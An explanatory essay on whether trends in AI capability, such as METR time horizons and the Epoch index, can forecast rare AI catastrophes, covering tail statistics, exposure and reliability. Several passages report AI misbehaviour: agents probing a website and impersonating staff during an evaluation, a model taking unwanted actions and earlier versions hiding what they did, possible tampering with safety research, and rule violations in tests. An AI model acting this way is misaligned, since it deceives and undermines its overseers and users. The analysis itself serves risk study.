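# Can trends in AI progress forecast rare AI catastrophes?

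## What does forecasting a rare AI catastrophe involve?

Forecasting a rare artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe means estimating the probability that an AI system will cause, or be used to cause, extreme harm above a stated size within a stated period. In the more familiar task of forecasting AI progress, researchers measure what the best systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line.

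Predicting how capable the typical frontier system (one of the most advanced of its day) will be in two years is different from predicting how likely a single event of extreme harm is during those two years. Every batch of tests measures typical performance, but an event of extreme harm may appear once in the whole record or never. It may also depend on a particular user, a broken safeguard or a coincidence that no test included.

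### What a trend forecast measures

A trend forecast extends the past course of a measured quantity, which for AI is usually average or typical performance. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure it uses, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the AI agent on each task six times, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, so an agent with a two-hour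 horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes.

When METR introduced the time horizon, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts put the doubling time at four months, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and says the interval is wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer.

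If a forecaster starts from 16 hours anyway, two years of doubling every four months gives about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Doubling every seven months gives about 170 hours, or roughly a month.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities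 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard test sets) into one number per model, so that comparisons remain possible after any single benchmark reaches its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

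expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful.

Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the current frontier at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Those scores can't be combined with the 14-point annual rise because Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, and GPT-4 scored 126 in the edition that produced the 14-point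 figure.

There is disagreement about how far either series carries over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research tasks are shorter than the benchmarks imply and grow more slowly. This disagreement is about typical performance. Even if both series carried over fully to ordinary work, they would contain very little information about rare failures.

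One reason is that they don't cover very high success rates. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That may hold at 99%, but a system that succeeds 99% of the time still fails about once in a hundred tries, and the failures that matter here could be one in many millions. Epoch's index cannot distinguish a benchmark score of 99.9% from one of 99.99999%, because Epoch trims every score to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting the index.

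Averages also don't show which tasks a system fails. METR tested GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the 50% figure might think it had an even chance on every task. Neither series measures harm, how many people use a system or what they use it for.

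### Which event, and how severe

Severe AI harm broadly comes from misuse or loss of control. In a misuse incident, people use an AI system to do harm. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system causes harm or takes an unauthorised action that its operators did not intend and could not promptly stop. Loss-of-control incidents can be mild. For example, Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during an outside evaluation, AI agents probed its website and impersonated staff without reaching private data.

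A forecaster has to count different things for misuse and loss of control. For misuse, the forecaster counts attempts by people who want to cause harm. These people will search for inputs that get past the safeguards, so a failure rate measured on ordinary queries will be too low. For loss of control, the forecaster counts something closer to the hours that agents work with access to real systems. Some cases will fall into both categories, such as when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent.

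A forecast also needs a severity threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a 2026 survey of experts and forecasters, used two. The lower one is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A long failure of payment systems could do that much damage without killing anyone. The higher one is a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. Someone could consistently think the smaller event likely and the larger one remote, so a "probability of AI catastrophe" with no stated threshold is ambiguous.

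It also matters whether a forecast is about a single event or a year's total. The same report cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI for 2025. An annual total like this could pass $100 billion through a growing number of ordinary frauds, without any single extreme event.

Statisticians handle both points with the exceedance probability, which is the probability that harm in a given event or period exceeds a stated threshold. A full forecast gives this probability for each threshold, and it falls as the threshold rises. Tail events are outcomes above the highest thresholds, so extreme that the data contain few or none of them.

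### Exposure and the chance of at least one event

Getting from a failure rate to a number of events requires the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the failure could happen. Depending on the failure, these may be queries, agent-hours or attempted attacks. Then:

expected events = exposure × probability per occasion

Write N for the exposure and p for the probability. If the occasions are independent, the chance that none of them produces the event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which for small p is very close to exp(−N × p). Hence:

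chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−expected events)

When the expected number of events is small, the chance of at least one is nearly equal to that number, so 0.01 expected events means a chance of about 1%. The chance is 63% at one expected event and above 99.99% at ten.

In an invented example, a system fails dangerously once in 10 million uses, and people use it 100 million times a year, so the expected number of failures is 10 a year. Two years later, its successor fails only once in 100 million uses, but people use it 10 billion times a year, so the expected number rises to 100. To hold it at 10, the developers would have had to cut the failure rate to one in a billion, because the rate has to fall by the same factor as use rises.

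Most dangerous failures will presumably do little damage. Suppose that one in a thousand leads to harm above the chosen threshold:

| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected failures | 10 | 100 |
| Expected severe events | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one severe event | 1.0% | 9.5% |

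In this example, the average success rate rose from 99.99999% to 99.999999%, but the yearly chance of a severe event also rose, more than ninefold. A benchmark would hardly detect the change in the success rate, and any change it did detect would count as progress.

The table optimistically assumes that the share of failures that are severe stays constant. A more capable system may have wider permissions and act faster than people can intervene, in which case the same mistake would do more damage. If one in a hundred failures were severe, the later year would have an expected 1 severe event and a 63% chance of at least one. Better safeguards could instead lower the share.

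The other assumption is that failures are independent. The exponential formula requires this, but the multiplication doesn't, provided p is the average over all occasions. Many copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a single flaw can cause all of them to fail at once. Suppose the 100 expected failures all stem from one flaw, which has a 10% chance of existing and would cause 1,000 failures if it did. The expected number is still 100, but the chance of seeing any failure during the year drops from near certainty to 10%.

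In some industries, engineers can put real numbers into these formulas. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight-hour. A flight-hour is a well-defined occasion, and aviation has a long record of them. Navaie argues that no such target makes sense yet for AI alignment (the effort to keep capable systems' behaviour compatible with human values), which lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. A general-purpose system can receive a practically unlimited range of inputs, so it is unclear what a complete list of occasions would contain.

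### Heavy tails and changing conditions

Counting events is enough to forecast harm when they are all about the same size. But harm often varies enormously between events, and how it varies determines how well past losses predict future ones. Adult height has a thin tail. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average, and adding one more person barely changes the mean of a large sample. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an event falls so slowly with its size that a few large events can make up most of the total. If events with ten times the harm are a fifth as common, each tenfold increase in size contributes twice as much expected harm as the one before. Most of the risk then comes from events larger than any on record, and the average past loss will probably underestimate future losses.

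Navaie treats AI risk as heavy-tailed, using the term "fat-tailed", and concludes that average performance is the wrong thing to summarise. The conclusion follows if the premise is right. But we lack the base rates needed to set a numerical target, and without them the shape of the tail is also hard to establish from data. For now, the heavy tail is a reasonable working assumption.

Any extension of past data also assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events stays the same through the forecast period. A trend forecast can relax this assumption slightly by allowing change at a constant rate, but the rate of AI progress has itself changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024 and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*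 relays a METR estimate from November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times).

Harm from AI depends not only on capability but also on the number of users, the permissions they grant, the skill of attackers and the safeguards, which companies may tighten after a scare. Because these factors change, risk can rise, fall or jump even when capability improves steadily. A capability trend alone therefore can't support a conclusion about rare catastrophes.

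## When does a change in the average tell us how often extremes occur?

When the whole distribution shifts without changing its width or shape, we can work out how often extremes occur from the change in the average. A forecaster who knows this is happening can soundly forecast tail events by extending the trend in the average.

Katz, Brush and Parlange (2005), in *Statistics of Extremes*, describe a distribution by its location (where the centre lies), its scale (how widely values spread) and its shape, which determines how quickly the tails fall away. A trend in the average is a trend in location. Forecasting extremes from that trend also requires knowing how scale and shape change, if at all.

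### When only the mean moves

Suppose the harm from one deployment of an AI system, measured on an arbitrary scale, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 1. If harm of 4 or more counts as a catastrophe, about one deployment in 32,000 would be catastrophic.

If the mean moves 0.5 towards catastrophe and nothing else changes, the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations away instead of 4, and the probability rises to 23 in 100,000, about seven times as high. The same shift makes harm above 2 three times as likely and harm above 5 twelve times as likely. With a fixed spread and shape, the rarer the event, the more a trend in the average multiplies its probability.

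Climate scientists know this effect well. Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) note in *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* that a small change in mean temperature can produce a large change in the number of extremely hot days. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, gives the example of a rise in mean rainfall that turns a 100-year flood into a 25-year flood with no other change in the distribution. For temperature, the Dutch weather institute KNMI considers it a reasonable first assumption that the whole distribution shifts without changing shape. It expects exceptions where snow and ice disappear or soils dry out, because temperatures in climate models become more variable there.

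Some of the best observational evidence that averages can predict extremes comes from medicine. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, report that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose and his colleagues compared 52 centres in 32 countries. More people had hypertension where average blood pressure was higher, more drank heavily where average weekly alcohol intake was higher, and more were overweight where average body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) was higher. Rose inferred that the whole population moves together, so one can predict the number of extreme cases from the average. If AI harm behaved this way, a forecaster would mostly need a good measure of average harm.

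### When the spread changes

If the mean instead stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises by 25%, to 1.25, a trend forecast would show no change in the average. But the threshold would be only 3.2 standard deviations away, and catastrophe would be about 22 times as likely as it was at the start.

Katz and Brown reached the general result in 1992, in a paper on climate extremes. They showed that the frequency of extremes is more sensitive to variability than to the mean, and increasingly so for more extreme events. The derivation is short. Write μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation and c for the threshold. Then:

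chance of exceeding c = 1 − F(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ

Here z is the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, and F(z) is the probability of a value below z once the distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Differentiating gives the effect of a small change in each quantity, with f as the density (the height of the curve):

effect of a small rise in μ = f(z) / σ

effect of a small rise in σ = z × f(z) / σ

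Dividing the second expression by the first leaves z, so for an event four standard deviations from the mean, a small increase in the standard deviation has four times the effect of an equal increase in the mean. As Meehl and colleagues point out, variability matters more only when the event is more than one standard deviation from the mean. The derivation doesn't require a normal distribution, only that the distribution's shape stays the same while its mean and standard deviation change.

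The result compares changes of equal size, so a large enough change in the mean can still affect extremes more than a change in variability does. For example, at a threshold of 4, the mean has to improve by 4 × 0.25, or 1, to cancel a rise of 0.25 in the standard deviation.

Suppose the mean improves by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the new standard deviation is 1.25. The average deployment is now safer, but catastrophe is about five times as likely as at the start, at 16 in 100,000. Harm above 1 is about a quarter less common than before, harm above 2 is exactly as common, and harm is more common only at thresholds above 2. A safety team that tracked only the average and the frequent minor incidents would see both improve and miss the increased risk of catastrophe.

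Climate research gives mixed evidence on how often real distributions widen like this. Venema reviews it in *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013). Della-Marta and colleagues attributed about 25% of the increase in hot summer days in Western Europe to greater variance, and about 40% in its central part. Schär and colleagues found that the European heat wave of 2003 was extremely unlikely if only the mean had changed, but that greater variability could account for it. Venema adds that temperatures may simply not follow a normal distribution. Rhines and Huybers, however, attributed frequent summer extremes to a change in the mean, not the variance.

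Pooling data can make it look as if variability has increased when it hasn't. If some regions warm faster than others, their combined temperatures spread out even if no single place has become more variable. AI data could mislead in the same way, since a dataset that pools fast-improving and slow-improving models will spread out even if no individual model has become more erratic.

The high and low extremes of a variable can also change differently. In the climate simulations of *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015), warm extremes in the United States generally followed the summer mean, but cold extremes changed over 50% more than the winter mean at most inland locations. A forecaster who had tested the method only on summer heat would not have known that it would fail for winter cold.

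METR's time horizons are a suggestive AI example. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its highest published figure at the time. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% success the order reversed, with 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 had a flatter success curve, so it did better on long tasks but was no more reliable on short ones.

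The evidence for that reversal is weak, because five minutes is a small gap and METR's range for the OpenAI model's horizon at 50% success ran from 75 to 350 minutes. These are also ordinary task failures, not harms. Still, one model's 50% horizon was nearly 80% longer than the other's with no gain at 80% success, and a chart of 50% horizons would show only the improvement.

### When the shape is wrong

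In the last version of the example, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as at the start, but harm follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have that standard deviation. This distribution is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier. The chance of catastrophe is now 308 in 100,000, about 97 times the chance under the normal distribution.

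| Distribution of harm | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of harm above 4, per 100,000 | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, at the start | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Normal, worse average | 0.5 | 1 | 23 | 7 times |
| Normal, wider spread | 0 | 1.25 | 69 | 22 times |
| Normal, better average and wider spread | −0.5 | 1.25 | 16 | 5 times |
| Student t, same average and spread | 0 | 1 | 308 | 97 times |

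Ordinary data would barely distinguish the two shapes. Harm above 2 occurs 2.3% of the time under the normal curve and 2.0% under the Student t, so the heavy-tailed distribution looks slightly safer at that level. But harm above 3 is about five times as likely under the Student t, and harm above 5 is more than 5,000 times as likely. Katz and colleagues criticise the common practice of choosing a distribution that fits the bulk of the data and assuming that it fits the tails too.

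The shape of the distribution also affects how much a shift in the mean matters. Moving the mean 0.5 towards the threshold makes catastrophe seven times as likely under the normal curve, but only 46% more likely under the Student t, where the probability starts much higher. Someone who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would underestimate the danger and overestimate how much it depended on the trend.

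The link between mean and extremes can break completely for power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by a constant factor. *Scaling in the Timing of Extreme Events* (2014) covers power laws that hold up to some largest scale and then cut off. The outcome depends on the tail exponent, which says how quickly the probability of larger events falls. At an exponent of 1, the probability of exceeding a given size falls tenfold when the size rises tenfold. For exponents between 0 and 1:

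scale of the largest events ∝ mean^(1 / (1 − exponent))

If the exponent is 0.5 and the mean doubles, the largest events have therefore become four times as large. If events with ten times the harm are a fifth as common, the exponent is about 0.7, and a doubled mean implies that the largest events have become ten times as large. If the exponent is above 1, small events account for nearly all of the mean, and the largest events can grow without noticeably changing it.

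The formula also uses the true mean, which a short record of heavy-tailed losses will probably underestimate.

The average can still seem to predict extremes when a distribution changes shape, as happened with body weight. Penman and Johnson objected that Rose had compared different countries and assumed that a single country would follow the same pattern over time. They found that the distribution of BMI in Mississippi became more skewed between 1990 and 2003, with the upper tail stretching out while the lower end moved little. The correlation between mean BMI and the prevalence of obesity was still 0.93, so a high correlation is poor evidence that the whole distribution is shifting together. Obesity is also common enough that researchers can check this relationship every year, which they can't do for a catastrophe.

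### Thresholds and feedback

Penman and Johnson attribute the stretched tail to feedback, because the more a person weighs, the easier it is to gain more weight. Many small effects that add together tend to produce a normal distribution, but effects that multiply produce a skewed one with a long upper tail. Harm from AI could plausibly multiply, for example if one compromised agent can compromise others.

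Suppose each compromised agent compromises R others on average. While R is below 1, the expected total from one initial compromise is:

expected total = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 agents when R is 0.5, about 3.3 when R is 0.7 and 10 when R is 0.9. Another step of the same size takes R to 1.1, where the formula no longer applies. If the number that each agent compromises varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), there is about an 18% chance that the chain continues until it runs out of targets or someone intervenes. The size of the worst events changes abruptly when R passes 1, even though R rises smoothly, so a forecaster who had seen totals of 2, 3.3 and 10 might wrongly expect 30 next.

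Perrier (2025) formally models such critical values in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In this model, some property of an AI system fluctuates at random, such as the computing power used in training, the system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state with zero losses until that property crosses a critical value, when it jumps to a different state in which losses can be large. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is therefore practically the same as the probability of crossing the critical value.

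That conclusion is valid if losses are already enormous just past the critical value, as the proof assumes. But it doesn't apply to Perrier's main example, in which the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. In that case losses start small and become very large only far past the critical value. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance, so it has a heavy tail only if the fluctuating property has one.

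The weaker conclusion still seems useful because a large loss can't occur without a crossing, so the probability of crossing is an upper limit on the probability of a large loss. If harm works this way, a forecaster should estimate how close the system is to the critical value, because average losses remain at zero until the first crossing. But Perrier's paper contains no data, and which property would be critical in a real AI system is still an open question.

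### Conditions for the inference

We can forecast extremes from an average only if the distribution keeps the same shape, we have measured its spread, we know the exposure, and we have shown that the average is linked to the harm.

A stable shape is the hardest of these to confirm, because the evidence lies in the part of the distribution with the least data. Understanding the mechanism can partly make up for the scarce data. KNMI can predict where temperature variability should increase because it understands how snow and dry soil affect temperature. An AI forecaster would similarly need reasons to think that failures don't spread or amplify themselves, and that conditions won't pass a critical value between now and the forecast period.

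The forecaster has to measure the spread precisely. In the worked example, underestimating the standard deviation by 4% would nearly halve the estimated chance of catastrophe. Even if harm were exactly normally distributed, estimating the standard deviation to within 4% would take about 1,200 independent observations. The spread can change, as long as the forecaster knows how it changes with the mean. Meehl and colleagues give the example of rainfall, which usually follows a gamma distribution (a skewed curve with no negative values). When the mean of this distribution rises, the variance usually rises too, which helps explain why increases in total rainfall show up disproportionately in the heaviest downpours.

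Exposure matters because the curve gives only the probability of a catastrophe per deployment. Seven times as many deployments would raise the expected number of catastrophes as much as moving the mean by 0.5. Meehl and colleagues report that the number of weather events causing more than $5 million in insured losses in the United States doubled during the 1990s. Total losses rose sharply, but the average loss per event did not increase. Exposure can also change in response to the trend. If frosts become rarer, farmers may plant earlier and face the same risk of a damaging frost as before, or a greater one.

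Finally, a forecaster has to connect the average to harm. The worked example assumes this connection, since it takes the mean of harm itself. The main AI trends measure success at tasks, so a forecaster needs a further argument that a given change in success shifts the distribution of harm by a known amount. Writing for METR (2026), one of the time horizon research's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The measurements also depend on modelling choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

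To test the link, researchers could forecast the number of moderately severe incidents from the capability trend, then count how many occur. This would be a better test than comparing strong and weak models at a single date, which wouldn't establish the link for the same reason that Rose's comparison of countries couldn't show how one country would change. If the forecasts succeeded over several generations of models, they would justify some confidence at that level of severity. Extending them to a catastrophe would still depend on the shape of the tail.

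## As AI systems improve on average, do severe failures become less likely?

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. It judged the model to be its best-aligned release so far, meaning roughly that the model's behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

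The risk is that the model, acting on its own initiative inside an organisation, tampers with systems or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. This excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The model was much more capable than its predecessors, people let it work more autonomously, and its skill at software and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions. The system card, a safety report released with the model, compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by leading harder climbs in more remote places.

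A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Anthropic assesses these separately. Better alignment should make attempts rarer, but greater capability can make each attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a new model attempts harmful actions a tenth as often as the old one, is three times as likely to succeed at each attempt, and works in sensitive settings five times as much. The expected number of successful harmful actions is then 0.1 × 3 × 5 = 1.5 times what it was.

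Those numbers are invented, and Anthropic's comparison with earlier models is a judgement, not a count of severe failures. The company did observe the model taking actions its developers would not want in order to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model hid what they were doing. But Anthropic had not quantified how well it screened training environments for problems, and it knew that the screening had missed some. A developer also has an interest in calling its own product's risk very low, and much less interest in saying that the risk has risen, so Anthropic's claim that the risk has risen is probably the more credible of the two.

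Two of Anthropic's arguments bear directly on trend forecasts. The first is that earlier models had shown no signs of pursuing dangerous hidden goals despite heavy use, which is some evidence that the next model won't either. Anthropic gave this evidence less weight than before because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. A clean record is weaker evidence about the next system when capability grows faster.

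The other argument is that a rare bad behaviour might appear in just those situations that offer a chance to do serious harm, which is Anthropic's main worry about some kinds of misalignment. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in a million, and one task in a million offers such a chance. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in a trillion tasks. If the same unusual circumstances produce both, they could coincide once in a million. The average rate of misbehaviour is the same in either case, so a forecaster who knew only that rate could misjudge how often the two coincide by a factor of a million.

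### How far reliability has risen with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared progress in accuracy with progress in reliability. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks whose answers an earlier check had confirmed. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random 20% of the time.

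They divided reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability.

Over 24 months, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although the newer models were much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

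The measure of consistency shows how accuracy and reliability can separate. If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

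This is only indirect evidence about severe failures, since an agent could also do something harmful very consistently. The safety results are more relevant and more encouraging. Recent frontier models broke the rules on τ-bench much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each developer complied best. The rules included checking a customer's identity and charging the correct amount. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for safety, but can't confirm it because developers keep their training methods secret. At the levels of severity this test could detect, models that performed better on average also behaved more safely.

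Whether the improvement extends to catastrophes is much harder to tell from these scores. The researchers gave violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and calculated:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent with minor violations in 20% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.95, the same as an agent with the most serious kind in 5% of tasks. The severity scale stops at 1, so the worst possible violation counts as much as four minor ones, however much damage it would do. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages hide this kind of risk, so they keep safety out of the overall score. Their test also had only 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each), so a violation that happens once in 1,000 runs would most likely not appear. An AI model judged the violations, and nobody was trying to make the agents misbehave.

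### From 50% success to 99.9%

Time horizons also let us compare typical performance with reliability, because METR calculates them at both 50% and 80% success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207 days for the 50% horizons. Reliability at the 80% level has therefore improved about as fast as typical performance.

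*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model that extends this relationship to any success rate. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the work would take a person. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and a mistake on any one of them made the agent fail the whole task.

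Under this assumption the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Write T for the 50% horizon and t for the length of a task:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / T)

A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, and one twice as long has a 25% chance. Solving for the length of task that an agent completes with probability p gives:

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Ord's model predicts that the 80% success horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

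The horizon at 99% success is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and at 99.9% it is about 1/693. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon tenfold, because at high success rates, a tenth the chance of failure requires a task a tenth as long. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, a system reaches 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after it reaches 50%. The lag for 99.9% is about six years. If horizons doubled every four months, the lags would be about two and three years.

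If the model is right, a trend in the 50% horizon is informative about reliability. When the horizon doubles, the hazard halves, and the chance of failing a given short task nearly halves too. But people may respond by giving the system longer tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 71% chance of completing a half-hour task, which is the same chance an agent with a two-hour horizon has on a one-hour task. If task lengths grow as fast as the horizon, the failure rate per task doesn't fall.

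Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as a task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and no longer considered a constant hazard the best description.

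A falling hazard may sound reassuring, but it has an awkward consequence for high success rates. If failures bunch near the start, even short tasks carry a noticeable chance of failure. For a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate p is:

t = T × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1 / k)

METR's own curve is logistic, and METR gives the corresponding formula, in which β measures how steeply success falls with task length:

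t = T × (1/p − 1)^(1 / β)

Here is what the three curves imply for a system with a 50% horizon of one hour, with β set to 1 and k set to 0.6, close to the value that Ord reports for most models:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

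The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% success, 17 at 99% and 78 at 99.9%. An estimate of 0.07 seconds is too short to describe a meaningful human task, which suggests that the curves are unreliable in this range. But the available data aren't enough to determine which curve to drop. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. He estimated that distinguishing them at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain".

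Even the 80% horizons depend on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives could as much as double them for recent models. Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that the published values are off by a factor of about ten once the analysis allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

The 50% horizon can also be a misleading guide to reliability, because it can fall when a model becomes more reliable. METR showed this by taking the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The resulting hypothetical model is better than the real one on these tasks and equal to it on all the others. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted logistic curve steeper.

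Real models occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, prompted by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If AI systems have a similar cap, they can't reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks unless developers raise the cap, however long the 50% horizon becomes.

### Whether the hazard falls during a task

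For systems that run for a long time, it matters whether the hourly risk of failure rises or falls during the run. Short tests overstate the danger of each additional hour if an agent becomes more reliable as it works, and understate it if its errors compound.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a time horizon curve can't establish that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard is constant within every task. The agent's average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The rate drops little between one and two hours because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks of either length, so almost all its successes are on easy tasks. The curve can therefore flatten even if the hazard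 doesn't fall within any task.

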